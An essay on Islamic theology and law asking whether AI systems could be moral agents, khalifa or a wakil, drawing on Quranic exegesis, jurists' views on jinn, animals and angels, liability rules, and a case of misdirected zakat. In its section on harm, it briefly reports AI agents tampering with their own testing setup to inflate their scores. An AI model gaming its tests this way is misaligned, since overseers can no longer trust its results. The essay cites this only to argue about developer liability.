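Sarra Tlili, the critic of vicegerency, thinks accountability extends well beyond humans and jinn. In 6:38 God says that the animals on the earth and the birds in the air are "communities like you" and that they will be gathered to their Lord, and in 81:5 the wild beasts are gathered at the end of the world. Tlili told LastProphet.info that most interpreters take this gathering to mean that God will resurrect animals and reward or punish them for what they did, and she concludes that God holds even an ant to account.

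Tlili's best evidence that an animal can make a moral choice is the hoopoe in sura 27. Solomon, who understands the speech of birds, finds the hoopoe missing from his troops and threatens to slaughter it unless it has a good excuse. It returns with news of the queen of Sheba, and he says he will find out whether it is telling the truth or lying. She reasons that Solomon could not suspect the bird of lying unless it could lie. This seems right about the hoopoe, but the story concerns a prophet with miraculous gifts, and a commentator could hold that the bird was exceptional too.

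The gathering of the animals is harder to dismiss, because 6:38 covers every kind. A hadith in *Sahih Muslim* adds that on the Day of Resurrection the hornless sheep will get redress from the horned one. Al-Nawawi, the thirteenth-century jurist, comments that this redress evens things out between the two sheep and is not a penalty under taklif, which does not apply to animals.

Most jurists would agree with al-Nawawi, and al-Amidi's reason was that an animal cannot understand a command. Tlili accepts part of this. She cites al-Qurtubi for the point that animals do not have to follow the rules God gave humans, but she suggests that animals have their own duties, unknown to humans, and may be accountable for them.

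Muslim jurists left any judgement of animals to God, whereas medieval European courts sometimes tried pigs for killing children. The jurists' practice shows that a creature exempt from human law, such as an ant, could still be answerable to God. Someone who argues that AI systems are not accountable because no Islamic law applies to them would therefore also have to show that they are not answerable to God.

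Still, animals are a weaker counterexample than the jinn. Several plain verses and the agreement of scholars support the accountability of the jinn, while Tlili has to infer the accountability of animals from a few passages that other Muslims interpret differently. If al-Amidi is right about why animals are exempt, their exemption also gives little support to the claim that the trust belongs to humans alone. He exempts them because of what they cannot understand, so he would presumably have had to reconsider an animal that could understand it.

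### Angels

The angels are better evidence for excluding machines, at least from the office of khalifa, because God passes over them in 2:30 despite their intelligence. God announces the appointment before teaching Adam the names of things, which counts against the objection that the angels were passed over because they did not know the names.

In his last major work of theology, al-Razi ranked angels above humans. He argued that Adam knew more than only the angels who serve on earth, and that Adam's office was also limited to the earth. If he was right, God did not choose the most knowledgeable creature for the office, so a machine that knew more than every human would have no claim to it on that account.

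The angels are harder to use as evidence that a machine could not be responsible. They obeyed God's order to bow to Adam, and God condemned Satan, who was one of the jinn according to 18:50, for refusing it. Both the angels and Satan understood what God wanted. Most Muslims believe that angels do not disobey God, citing 66:6, so the relevant difference seems to be that Satan could refuse. The mountains in the *Jalalayn* also suggest that understanding alone does not make a being responsible, since they understand God's offer without coming under the duties. But Satan, who had a will of his own as well as understanding, was no more human than the angels.

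### Beings that the Quran does not mention

The Quran mentions jinn, animals and angels, but not AI systems. A defender of the argument about machines can therefore argue from silence that machines are not accountable, because God has told people who is accountable and did not include machines.

An omission is good evidence of exclusion only where one would expect a complete list, and the verses about accountability do not read like one. Verse 51:56 says that God created jinn and humans only to worship Him. The word "only" limits the purpose for which He created them, not the number of creatures that have this purpose. Verse 16:8 also suggests that the Quran does not name every created thing, since after mentioning horses, mules and donkeys it says that God creates things its hearers do not know.

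A believer can strengthen the argument by pointing out that God, unlike a human author, knew that people would one day build these machines and chose not to mention them. But He also knew about organ transplants, and jurists do not conclude from the Quran's silence about transplants that Islam has nothing to say about them. Kurnaz (2024) explains in *Transhumanism as a Challenge for Islamic Law* that Islamic law derives norms from the sources and extends them to new issues.

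Kurnaz also describes a principle that helps the defender more. Scholars agree that human beings start out free of obligation, so a jurist has to justify each obligation separately. It would be odd to treat machines more strictly than people, so anyone who thinks an AI system is under taklif has to prove it. Until then, Muslims may reasonably assume that it is not.

That assumption can change with the evidence, as it does whenever a child grows up. According to Kurnaz, jurists usually looked for the bodily signs of puberty, with a minimum age of nine for girls and twelve for boys, and set the age at fifteen for both if the signs did not appear. A machine will never reach puberty, but Muslims hold the jinn responsible even though nobody knows at what age a jinn matures. So the bodily signs are a practical way to tell when a human has become a mukallaf, and they cannot be a condition for every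 kind of creature.

The jinn also show that the Quran's silence can mislead. No verse describes God offering them the trust or the jinn accepting it, so someone who knew only 33:72 might wrongly conclude that they were not accountable. *An Excerpt from Animals in the Qur'an* (Tlili, 2015) makes a similar point about nature as a whole: "absence of evidence cannot be taken as evidence of absence". The defender can fairly reply that other verses correct the mistake about the jinn, but no verse corrects the same conclusion about machines.

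The Muslim physicists Mimouni and Guessoum consider a similar case in *Islam and Extraterrestrial Life*. They think that intelligent beings on other planets would be accountable to God. They cite 42:29, where God has scattered living creatures through the heavens and the earth, and 19:93–95, where everyone in the heavens and the earth comes to Him singly on the day of judgment. They also point out that in 17:70 God prefers the children of Adam to "many" of His creatures, not all.

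These verses leave room for accountable aliens but do not prove that any exist. The passage around 19:93 rejects the idea that God has a son, and its main point is that everyone else is His servant. Some classical commentators thought that the creatures of 42:29 all lived on earth, and others included angels. Scholars still discuss whether other beings could be morally accountable. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment article describes a 2022 conference that discussed the moral accountability of other sentient beings. According to the contents listed by Logos, the resulting book has a chapter by David Solomon Jalajel on "nonhuman moral personhood" in classical Sunni theology and law. Jörg Matthias Determann, one of the book's editors, told Geeska that contact with aliens would raise the question of whether Muslims should class them ethically with humans or with animals. This suggests that not everyone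 agrees that the Quran names all possible moral agents.

### The end of prophecy

Machines differ from aliens in one important respect. Mimouni and Guessoum suggest that some of the 124,000 prophets mentioned in Muslim tradition may have gone to other worlds, so an alien species could have received its charge long ago. They even mention a report, which they call extreme, in which Ibn Abbas speaks of other earths with prophets like Noah, Jesus and Muhammad. No prophet can have gone to AI systems before anyone built them, and Muslims believe that no prophet will come after Muhammad. This gives the defender a better argument than silence alone:

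1. A being comes under God's commands only if God addresses it through revelation.
2. The existing revelation addresses only humans and jinn.
3. Prophecy has ended, so there will be no further revelation.
4. Therefore no machine will ever come under God's commands.

Nearly all Muslims would accept the third premise. The first is close to the Ashari view of obligation, which the Mutazila rejected. Kurnaz reports that the Shia, like the Mutazila, hold that people can grasp good and evil without revelation, but that neither group developed a legal theory independent of the religious sources. Even a rationalist would therefore need a religious text to show that a machine had to pray, though not to show that it should avoid cruelty.

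The second premise is the doubtful one. The Quran keeps gaining new addressees, because everyone born since Muhammad's death has come under it without a new prophet. A defender of the premise will reply that these people belong to a kind that God had already addressed. But the jinn of sura 72 did not receive a prophet of their own kind. They heard a human being recite the Quran, understood it and believed. There is no obvious reason why another kind of being could not come under the same message in the same way, if it could understand what it heard and choose whether to obey.

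One of the hadiths in *The accountability of the jinn* gives this reply some support. In it Muhammad says, "I have been sent to all of creation", and adds that the line of prophets ends with him. If the last message is for all of creation, a new kind of being would not need another. The fourteenth-century jurist al-Subki took "all of creation" to include both humans and jinn.

The hadith is not strong evidence for machines, though. Muhammad is listing the ways in which God favoured him over earlier prophets, who were sent to their own peoples, so he may mean only that his message is for everyone. The message must also have some limit, since nobody takes his words to impose duties such as fasting on stones. Readers can limit it to beings that can understand and choose, which would include a machine with those abilities, or to the kinds that God names, which would exclude every machine. Al-Subki's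 comment does not decide between these limits, because he was explaining whom the words include, not whom they exclude.

Without a new prophet, Muslims would have to interpret existing texts, as they do with other new questions, to decide whether a machine could bear the trust, and the answer need not always be no.

### How much exclusivity the denial needs

A defender of the argument can claim that only humans and jinn are accountable, rather than humans alone, and still exclude AI systems, which are neither. This version also has better support in the Quran, where God often addresses humans and jinn together.

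But including the jinn makes the argument harder to complete. As long as only humans seemed to be responsible, the defender could say that responsibility came with being human. Now the defender has to explain what humans and jinn share that machines lack. If the answer is reason and choice, 33:72 no longer excludes a machine that has both. The defender could instead answer that God has addressed humans and jinn, much as the covenant argument holds that He made an agreement with humankind. But the defender would still have to show that God will hold no other kind of being accountable, and neither 33:72 nor 51:56 says so.

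Verses about human honour do not show that God gave the trust to humans alone. Mohamed (2025), in *Towards a contemporary Islamic environmental ethics*, holds that God has uniquely honoured human beings and created animals for their benefit, while giving animals a sacred value too. A Muslim may well add that machines rank far below people, but a lower rank does not rule out responsibility. If humans are the noblest creatures, the jinn rank below them, and God still judges the jinn.

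The texts therefore give a Muslim good grounds to presume that today's AI systems are not accountable to God, because nobody has shown that these systems understand His commands or that His commands apply to them. To rule out accountability for every possible machine, a defender of the argument needs the principle that God holds a kind of being accountable only if revelation names it. Some Muslims may find that principle convincing, but it would exclude machines even if 33:72 were not in the Quran. The argument would then rest on a general view about revelation, not on the trust.

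## Whether vicegerency is a status or a function

Even if khalifa in 2:30 means "deputy" and every human being is one, the argument against AI moral agency still needs the claim that nothing else could be a deputy. That claim depends on what kind of position a deputy holds. On the status reading, God gave a rank to human beings as such, and they keep it however they behave, just as a monarch's eldest child is heir to the throne whether or not she would rule well. On the function reading, khalifa names work that someone has to do and answer for, as "night watchman" does.

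### Support for a status

Verse 17:70 best supports the status reading. In it, God says that He has honoured the children of Adam, carried them on land and sea, given them good things and preferred them to many of His creatures. A Yaqeen Institute paper on human nature cites the verbs for "honoured" and "preferred" as evidence of God's high regard for humanity. Al-Hafi (2023), in *Human Dignity in the Holy Quran*, describes dignity as a God-given status that distinguishes humans from all other creatures. God attaches no condition of faith or good conduct in this verse, and "the children of Adam" include newborns and criminals, so the honour seems to come with being human.

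The story of the angels' prostration also supports this reading. God orders them to bow to Adam, who has not yet achieved much. In 17:62 Satan refuses and complains about "this one whom You have honoured above me", using the same verb that God uses of all Adam's children in 17:70. In 7:11 God tells people that He created and shaped "you", in the plural, and then told the angels to bow to Adam, which suggests that Adam represented his descendants. Together these verses are good evidence that God gave humanity a rank it did not earn.

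They are weaker evidence that this rank is vicegerency, because none of them contains the word khalifa. God could honour humans with transport and good food without making them his deputies.

In *Who is Man?*, the Iranian philosopher Seyyed Hossein Nasr connects status and function. He holds that every creature reflects some of God's qualities but only human beings reflect all of them, which makes them central to the world and is why they are called God's deputies (khalifa). He thinks people can no more escape this position than they can avoid being born at a particular time and place. But they may use its power to rule the earth only while they submit to God as His servants, and he complains that modern people want to be khalifa without being servants. In his view, someone can lose the right to use the office and still hold it, just as a drunk surgeon may not operate but is still a surgeon.

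### Support for a function

In 6:165, one of the verses about testing, God calls people khala'if, a plural of khalifa. Unlike 17:70, this verse connects the word with a purpose. In 11:61, the prophet Salih tells the people of Thamud that God brought them forth from the earth and settled them in it. The Arabic verb for "settled" can also mean that He asked them to build on the earth or cultivate it, and many modern writers think it describes the khalifa's job.

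In 7:74, Salih uses another plural of khalifa for Thamud and, in the same verse, mentions the palaces they build on the plains and the houses they carve in the mountains. He does not call them khalifas in 11:61. In both verses, however, he is listing God's favours to persuade people to worship Him. The building looks more like a gift Thamud should be grateful for than a task God needed them to perform.

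Chauki Lazhar's *Vicegerency in Islamic Thought and Scripture* (2023) develops the function reading furthest. Lazhar calls vicegerency an "existential function", meaning the work for which human beings exist. He contrasts this with the historian Ibn Khaldun (d. 1406), who treated vicegerency as a fact about human existence, not a task. According to Mehdi Berriah, who reviewed the book in 2024, Lazhar finds that most modern writers reduce the function to settling the earth and using its resources. Lazhar objects that in 51:56 God gives worship as the purpose of human creation. He also argues that a deputy must act on behalf of whoever appointed him. The earth runs on God's laws without human labour, and God does not live off its resources, so a miner who digs up copper is not standing in for God. The second objection is a good one and applies to anyone who treats economic development as the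 deputy's work.

Lazhar himself proposes that God established a balance in the human soul, in society and in the natural environment, and that His deputies must try to preserve and repair it. The universe already worships God by following His order, which Lazhar calls "cosmic Islam", and human beings join it through their own kind of worship, guided by revelation.

This partly answers Tlili's question about how creation managed before humans existed. It could manage perfectly well, and much of the deputies' work may be undoing damage they have caused. But Lazhar's objection to other writers is also a problem for his own theory. If the earth does not need human work, it is not obvious why its balance needs human maintenance. He could reply that the soul and society are different because people's choices help shape them, and nobody can give up envy on someone else's behalf. This reply is less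 convincing for the environment, unless the task there is mostly to avoid doing harm.

### Conferred and earned rank

*Agency, Rationality, and Morality* (Abul-Fadl, 2024) treats the khalifa's position as both a role in history and a status. Mona Abul-Fadl, an Egyptian political scientist, wrote the essay, which was published as a book after her death in 2008. She compares vicegerency with usufruct, the right to use someone else's property on the owner's terms. People are born into the position, but they have to live up to it and will account for how they used it.

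Her account of moral agency has three parts: cognition, will and a "coherent valuational core" that connects them. Reason is necessary, because people need it to understand revelation, but it is not enough. Her example is the unbelievers who stop their ears to avoid hearing the Quran. They can reason, but arrogance or fear of having to change their ways prevents them from listening. On this account, a machine that reasoned well and made choices would still not be a moral agent if it had no values connecting its reasoning and choices.

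Abul-Fadl says the core of values is commitment to one God. She probably means that everyone has this commitment by nature and can betray it. If only believers had it, an atheist who commits murder would not be a moral agent, and she cannot intend that, since she holds people responsible for denying God. She writes that being human depends on the breath God gave to Adam and on humanity's original pledge to Him, not on anatomy. A machine would therefore be excluded because it lacks the breath and the pledge, whatever its body is made of.

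Tlili argues that the status that matters is the kind God values, not rank based on species, and that its clearest signs are God's pleasure and what happens in the afterlife. In her LastProphet.info interview, she says that intelligence, like wealth, counts only if it brings its owner closer to God. She also cites a report that Muhammad rebuked people for sitting on their mounts in the street as if on chairs, telling them that an animal may be better than its rider because it may remember God more often.

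The Quran offers Tlili some support. In 49:13 the noblest people in God's sight are the most righteous. That verse compares only people, but in 22:18 the sun, the mountains, the trees and the animals bow to God along with many human beings, while many other people deserve punishment. Tlili adds that favouring one species for no reason would be hard to reconcile with God's justice. She accepts that God is free in theory to raise anyone He likes, but denies that the Quran describes Him as acting this way.

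The honour in 17:70 is difficult for her, though she thinks people usually misread the verses on God's preference for humans. She also distinguishes "conferred" from "earned" status, and the two are compatible. A citizen by birth may earn a medal or a prison sentence without becoming more or less of a citizen. Similarly, a cruel man could have the honour that God gives to all Adam's children and still rank below his donkey. Abul-Fadl accepts both kinds, but she applies the earned kind to people's standing among themselves.

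According to Murad, the mystic Ibn Arabi (d. 1240) thought that all humans have the potential for vicegerency but that only the "Perfect Human Being", who reflects all of God's names, attains it. Most adults would then not be khalifas. Ibn Arabi compares the perfect human to a king's seal on a treasury, which protects the treasure because nobody dares to break it, so the office does not consist of managing anything.

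### The teaching of the names

After announcing the khalifa, God teaches Adam "the names, all of them", shows the angels the things named and asks them for the names. They reply that they know only what He has taught them, and Adam tells them the names (2:31–33). If this knowledge qualified Adam for the office, the office depends on an ability that another being might also acquire.

*Detailed Exegesis*, part of the Shia commentary Tasnim, argues that knowledge of the names was the criterion for vicegerency, because God answers the angels with the names and denies neither that humans will shed blood nor that the angels praise Him. One objection is that the contest was unfair, because God had given Adam the answers. The commentary reports that Tabataba'i used this objection against the view that the names were ordinary words. If they were, the angels could have said that they would have deserved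 the office too if God had taught them the words, and they would have known as much as Adam once he recited them.

The commentary concludes that the names were the hidden realities of the heavens and the earth, which Adam could comprehend and the angels could not. *Selected Exegesis*, from the same work, adds that God "taught" Adam, whereas Adam only "informed" the angels. The angels therefore received a report about these realities without Adam's understanding of them.

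This makes the contest fairer but creates other problems. Ibn Abbas reportedly said the names were everyday ones, such as "sky", "sea", "horse" and "donkey". And if a khalifa has to understand hidden realities, few of Adam's descendants seem likely to qualify. *Subtleties and Allusions* considers whether righteous people share this knowledge in different measures, but that would still exclude infants and the wicked.

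The names may instead have been a sign of a choice God had already made. Ibn Kathir takes this view in a passage translated as *The Virtue of Adam over the Angels*, where he says that God taught Adam the names after the angels had bowed, and that the Quran mentions the teaching first to show how important Adam's position was. Verses 15:29 and 38:72 support this order of events. In both, God tells the angels to bow once He has shaped the human being and breathed His spirit into him, and He does not mention any names.

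The order of events does not show that Adam's knowledge was unnecessary. A shipping company may choose an apprentice and then teach her navigation, which she needs for the work even though it was not why the company chose her. Lazhar takes Adam's ability to name things as proof of his aptitude for the office, while Abul-Fadl says knowing the names qualified him and made it possible for God to give him commands. Both descriptions are compatible with God choosing Adam first and teaching him the names afterwards.

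On a third interpretation, God was showing the angels the righteous people for whose sake He had created Adam, not testing anyone's knowledge. Akram Nadwi gives this reading in *The Meaning of “And He Taught Adam the Names of All Things”*, following a report in al-Tabari that the names were those of Adam's descendants. Hussain (2024), in *Adam and the names*, also argues that the names included those of Adam's offspring. The pronouns for whatever God showed the angels are masculine plurals, which Arabic normally uses for persons. This suggests that God showed them people, but in 12:4 Joseph uses such a plural for the sun, the moon and the stars.

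The angels' complaint is better evidence. Hussain compares the scene with one in *Genesis Rabbah*, an ancient Jewish commentary, in which God tells the angels that man will be wiser than they are, then shows them animals that Adam can name and they cannot. That answers angels who doubt Adam's wisdom. In the Quran, the angels are worried about bloodshed, and Adam's ability to name animals would hardly reassure them. Good descendants would at least be a reason to create him despite the violence.

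The angels' complaint and the order of events both make it more likely that the names explained or confirmed God's choice than that they earned Adam the office. A language model can already produce every name on Ibn Abbas's list, in more languages than any one person speaks, so it would have a better claim to the office than an infant if vocabulary were the qualification. But if God had made His choice before Adam learned the names, the model's vocabulary gives it no claim.

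### Five cases

The table below applies both readings to five beings. It splits the function reading in two, because a deputy's work might be managing the earth or answering to God for its own conduct. The present AI agent is a program that plans and carries out tasks, such as scheduling irrigation for a valley, with little supervision.

| Being | Khalifa by status? | Khalifa if the function is managing the earth? | Khalifa if the function is answering to God? | Moral agent? |
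|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | Yes | No | Not yet | No |
| Competent adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jinn | No | Not now, though perhaps before Adam | Yes | Yes |
| Present AI agent | No | Partly | Not as far as anyone knows | Probably not |
| Imagined AI with understanding and will | No | Yes, if people put it in charge | Only if God holds it to account | Yes in the ordinary sense; a mukallaf only if God holds it to account |

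The last column stays the same whichever reading is correct, because moral agency depends on whether a being can understand, choose and be answerable for what it does. The jinn is a moral agent without holding the office, whether the office is a status or the function of managing the earth. On the status reading, the infant holds the office without being a moral agent, so neither the office nor moral agency implies the other. If the function is managing the earth, the irrigation program does some of the office's work without being a moral agent. The column for answering to God matches the last one much more closely, but only because the two columns record nearly the same thing.

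### Whether an AI system could hold the office

If useful work on the earth were enough to make something a khalifa, bees would qualify, since they pollinate crops. So even if vicegerency is a function, a machine that distributed water and farmland better than any ministry would not necessarily be a better khalifa than the officials it replaced.

A defender of the function reading can reply that someone can do part of a job without holding the post. A passer-by who puts out a fire does not become a firefighter, and she is not accountable for failing to attend the next one. In 6:165 God tests people in what He has given them, so the function may be to answer to Him for how they use it. Lazhar's theory also supports this reply, because part of the balance he describes lies within each person. Software might cut a city's pollution, but it cannot be patient or humble on its residents' behalf.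 On this version of the function reading, present AI systems do not hold the office, regardless of how much of the earth they help to run.

The jinn make the reply harder to defend. If the function is only to answer to God, jinn are khalifas too, and were before Adam, since God created them first. His announcement to the angels would then have contained little new. The defender can answer that a khalifa must account to God specifically for the earth, which God has not put the jinn in charge of. This fits the words "on earth" in 2:30. But an imagined AI with understanding and will, which people had put in charge of a region's rivers, would fit this description better than any jinn does. It would lack only God's decision to hold it to account, and the function reading does not show that He would never decide to do so.

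So a machine cannot become a khalifa merely by being useful. But someone would have to find out whether the imagined AI was answerable to God before deciding whether it was a khalifa, so the claim that it is not a khalifa cannot be evidence that it is not answerable. The status reading excludes the machine for certain, since it is not a child of Adam, but it also excludes the jinn, who are answerable to God. On either reading, a Muslim who wants to deny that the imagined AI is a moral agent needs a reason other than its not being a khalifa.

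### Moral standing without the office

In 33:72, God does not blame the heavens, the earth and the mountains for declining the trust. Elsewhere the mountains bow to Him, so a creature can lack the trust and still be good in God's eyes. This shows that lacking the trust is not a fault for which a creature deserves worse treatment, though it does not prove that a mountain can itself be wronged.

Animals are a clearer case, because most jurists exempt them from taklif and still protect them. *A Pro-Animal Ethic* (2016) explains that animals have hurma, or inviolability, in Islamic tradition. People may kill them for food, but may otherwise benefit from them only in ways that do not harm the animals' interests. Domestic animals have hurma both as someone's property and as animals in their own right. In the interview, Tlili gives an example from the Shafi'i school. If a sheep swallows a precious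 stone, Shafi'i jurists forbid or discourage killing it to recover the stone, even though people would eat the meat. Hanafi jurists, by contrast, accept almost any human benefit as a reason to kill an animal.

Whether people could wrong an AI system itself, and not only its owner, likewise depends on whether it has interests they can harm.

The International Institute of Islamic Thought's 2024 foreword to Abul-Fadl's essay does not separate this question from the question of agency. It describes the capacity for moral choice as the essence of the human being and treats talk of robot "rights" and "personhood" as a sign that people are losing sight of human uniqueness. It also quotes a description of a European proposal for "electronic personhood", which was meant to give the most advanced machines both rights and responsibilities. But an animal can have legal protection without legal responsibilities.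 Shafi'i jurists, for example, protect a sheep from someone who wants to recover a jewel it has swallowed.

Tlili offers another basis for standing, saying that a cat on the streets of Istanbul deserves good treatment because it remembers God and bows to Him. But in 17:44 everything praises God, and *Detailed Exegesis* considers reading this to mean that everything is conscious. A computer would then praise Him too, but so would a block of marble, and few people think a mason wrongs marble by cutting it. Praise in this sense therefore cannot explain why a cat deserves more care than a stone. The cat's capacity to suffer is a better explanation, and would also be a better test for a machine.

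## AI as a tool of human stewardship

Muslims who deny that AI is a moral agent usually also see it as one of the things God has made useful to people, and hold that the people who make and use it answer for what it does. *Humility or Hubris* (2026), an editorial in Canadian Muslim Journal, gives examples of good uses, such as catching diseases earlier and freeing community workers from paperwork, and says that AI can help people act as stewards of the earth. It argues that nobody can hand moral responsibility to an autonomous machine, because each person answers for his or her own deeds.

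The view holds that people are accountable for AI and that AI itself has no moral responsibility. The first claim is much easier to support, and it could be true even if the second were false, because people can share responsibility with another moral agent.

### Things made serviceable

According to Quran 45:13, God has made everything in the heavens and on earth serviceable to human beings, which is called taskhir in Arabic. Similar verses mention the sun, the moon and rivers, but 14:32 also mentions ships, which people build. A ship combines timber and wind with human design, much as an AI system combines silicon and electricity with human design. A Muslim can therefore include AI under taskhir without stretching the idea very far.

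A being can be serviceable to humans and still be a moral agent, so taskhir does not show that AI lacks moral agency. In 38:36–38, God makes the wind and devils serviceable to Solomon, and the devils build and dive for him. Devils can do wrong, and God judges them. In 43:32, a word from the same root describes people employing one another.

The other verse that supports the positive view, 4:58, commands people to return trusts to those entitled to them and to judge justly. Many commentators connect it with the key of the Kaaba, which Muhammad gave back to the family that kept it. The trusts here can be particular things in someone's care, and modern writers extend the idea to software and personal data. This use of amana does not depend on the disputed meaning of the trust in 33:72 or require humans to be the only creatures who bear a trust. A bank clerk, for example, is answerable for the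 money in her drawer even though other people also handle money.

### Who pays for harm

Islamic law has detailed rules about liability for harm (daman), and AbuTaleb and colleagues apply three of them to AI. A person who causes harm directly must pay for it even if the act was allowed, so a man who trips in a market and breaks a trader's jar owes her for it. A person who causes harm indirectly pays only if the act was impermissible and the link to the harm is firm. The jurists' standard example is someone who digs a well in a public road without permission and is liable when a traveller falls in. When one person causes harm directly and another indirectly, the direct causer usually pays. If someone pushes the traveller into the well, the pusher is liable rather than the digger.

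Liability is also separate from sin. The man who broke the jar owes compensation even though he did not sin, while someone who shoots at a neighbour and misses has sinned without owing any.

Using an ordinary instrument does not change these rules, since an archer causes a wound directly even though the arrow travels some distance. Animals are a harder case because they move by themselves. In one hadith, no compensation is owed for an injury caused by an animal. In another, people must guard their gardens by day, but the owners of livestock pay for what their animals damage at night. Many jurists reconciled such reports by asking whether someone was in control of the animal or should have been.

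AbuTaleb and colleagues argue that developers can deliberately constrain an AI system by making it stop when it is uncertain, adding checks on its output, and requiring a person's approval before it acts. So they reject the comparison between AI and a trained dog that does accidental damage, or a small child who breaks something in a shop. In their view, harm generally arises because a company releases an immature or opaque system into a risky setting, often for speed or profit. They conclude that the programmer, the deployer or the user is liable, depending on how the harm came about.

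The contrast between AI systems and animals is less sharp than AbuTaleb and colleagues suggest. An owner can restrain a dog with a lead, and developers sometimes fail to constrain their systems. The Canadian Muslim Journal repeats AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's example of AI agents that tampered with their own testing setup in the summer of 2026 to inflate their scores. But this doesn't excuse the developers. A company that cannot control a system should not put it where it could do serious harm, just as a farmer who cannot control his bull should not lead it through a market. The rules about animals therefore lead to much the same result as the argument AbuTaleb and colleagues prefer.

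### Whether an AI system can be a wakil

A wakil acts on behalf of another person, the principal, for instance by selling the principal's house or delivering alms. *Fiqh Muamalat* (2026), a set of study notes on Islamic commercial law, reports that most jurists require full legal capacity in both parties. The wakil must also accept the task voluntarily. An AI system would therefore be disqualified if it lacked capacity, and probably if it could not meaningfully refuse.

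The Hanafi school makes an exception that lets someone without full capacity act as a wakil, or agent, with a guardian's consent. A child old enough to understand a sale can therefore act for someone else before becoming a mukallaf, a person fully responsible before God. The exception doesn't cover today's AI systems if they lack even a child's understanding, but it does mean that who can be a wakil is a separate question from who is a moral agent.

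Sartawi, in *The Legal Problem of the Term Intelligent Agent and the Legal Personality*, denies that any object can be someone's legal agent, because objects lack personality and capacity. *Legal Capacity of the Intelligent Facilitator and its Impact on responsibility* objects to the term "intelligent agent" itself, because it assumes what must be proved about a program with no consciousness or discernment. This warning is fair. Engineers call a program an agent because it carries out tasks, but that doesn't make it anyone's legal representative.

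Harman, Zainal and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Digital Wakil*, consider software that chooses investments permitted under Islamic law. They think it can do much of the work of a wakil (agent), but they class it as a smart tool or "digital wakil" because it lacks legal capacity. In their view, it needs human oversight, and the institution that deploys it must take full responsibility.

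In a simple sale, such as buying a drink from a vending machine, jurists can treat the exchange as an agreement by conduct between the buyer and the machine's owner. Contracts negotiated by a program are more difficult. Saparwadi, Priyono and Setyowati (2026), in *Determining Legal Status and Liability of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence System*, ask whose offer the program expresses, and whether its user has consented to terms that nobody predicted. Islamic law requires consent and forbids serious uncertainty in contracts, so the answers could affect whether the contract is valid.

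They compare the program to a slave whose master has permitted him to trade, a recognized figure in classical law. Like the slave, the program works within limits that someone else sets. They hold the principal liable for what it does. Seyyed Hoseini and Pooryoosofizade (2026), in *Explanation of the smart slave theory in artificial intelligence contracts*, also prefer this comparison to the more popular theory of "smart tools".

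Comparing AI to an enslaved person explains how a program could conclude a binding deal without being a full legal person. But the comparison is awkward for anyone who denies that AI is a moral agent, because an enslaved Muslim was a mukallaf, who had to pray and could sin. His power to make contracts was limited because of his status, not because he lacked reason. Saparwadi and colleagues call their analogy a weaker kind and insist that AI is still a non-human instrument. Even so, their example shows that a being can work entirely under someone else's authority and still be answerable to God.

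The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits AI on six conditions, including a lawful purpose, the protection of information, and honesty and transparency in its use. It also recommends studying whether AI may have legal personality. Legal personality would not make AI a mukallaf, since a company has it and can own property and owe debts without being able to pray or sin.

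### A case of misdirected alms

Suppose a donor gives a charity 10,000 dollars of zakat, Islam's obligatory alms, with instructions to divide it equally among 40 poor households that the charity has approved. Each should get 250 dollars. The charity's AI agent checks for duplicate applications and makes the payments. Five of the families live with relatives who are also on the list, and the agent wrongly flags their applications as duplicates because of the shared addresses. It divides the money among the other 35 households, which get about 286 dollars each. The five excluded families lose 1,250 dollars in total.

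The donor has probably fulfilled her religious duty. Quran 9:60 includes the poor among those who may receive zakat, and all her money reached poor people. Most jurists do not require equal shares, or a payment to every poor household in reach. If the agent had paid a rich family instead, her position would be less certain, because jurists disagreed about whether someone who makes that mistake in good faith must pay again. She is also responsible for choosing a charity with reasonable care. If she had known that the charity often wrongly excluded people and said nothing, she would share the blame.

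The charity is the donor's wakil, and a wakil holds the principal's money as an amana. In law, a trustee does not have to replace money lost through no fault of his own, but he does if he was negligent or departed from his instructions. The donor told the charity to pay 40 households and it paid 35, so it probably owes the missing 1,250 dollars. It should use its own funds, since taking the money from next year's zakat would make other donors pay for the mistake.

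If the donor had left the division to the charity, the charity would be liable only if it had been negligent. The agent left out one household in eight, and an employee who compared the payments with the approved list would have noticed within minutes. The charity could hardly defend itself by saying that the agent made the decision, because it chose to let the agent pay people without that check.

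The developer is one step further removed from the loss. If the developer knew that the program treated shared addresses as duplicates and sold it to charities without a warning, it did something wrong that led to the loss and would be liable under the rule for indirect causes. If the charity ignored a clear warning from the developer, the charity should bear the cost. The employee who skipped the check to go home early may also have sinned, even if the charity pays the whole amount.

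The case is harder if everyone was careful and the error was unforeseeable. AbuTaleb and colleagues write that Islamic legal theory always traces accountability back to human choices. But under their own rules, an AI system cannot be a direct causer, and a person who causes harm indirectly is liable only if their act was impermissible. If the developer and the charity both caused the harm indirectly and neither did anything impermissible, nobody would have to pay.

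One way to close this gap is to treat the charity as the direct causer, like an archer, because it set the agent to work. The charity would then pay even if it was not at fault. Another remedy, which Saparwadi and colleagues suggest for cases involving several parties, is to combine guarantees with takaful, a form of cooperative insurance. If 50 charities each put 100 dollars into a fund, it could cover four mistakes of this size. Insurance would compensate the families, and no one would have to blame a person who had been careful.

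### Frameworks for makers and users

The rules on liability mostly apply after something has gone wrong. In a 2025 paper, Fatima Ali and four colleagues argue that Muslim writers on AI rely too heavily on the objectives and maxims of Islamic law, which jurists developed for legal problems. They prefer the trusteeship ethics of the Moroccan philosopher Taha Abdurrahman. His ethics starts from the trust described in Quran 33:72 and sets out three covenants on people's responsibility towards God, knowledge and creation.

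The Amaliah essay *Muslims and the Machine* (2026) turns the covenants into practical advice. It advises users to check what a chatbot tells them about Islam before repeating it, because a chatbot has no chain of teachers. It also says nobody should paste a friend's private messages into a chatbot without permission, because personal data is an amana (trust). On the covenant with creation, the essay cites an estimate that training GPT-3, an early language model, used about 700,000 litres of fresh water for on-site cooling. It adds that Muhammad discouraged wasting water even when washing at a flowing river.

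Trusteeship ethics covers wrongs for which courts might never award damages, such as betraying a friend's confidence. It is less useful for deciding who owes the five families 1,250 dollars. It relies only modestly on Quran 33:72, because it needs humans to bear the trust, but its advice would be the same if the jinn or some future machine bore it too.

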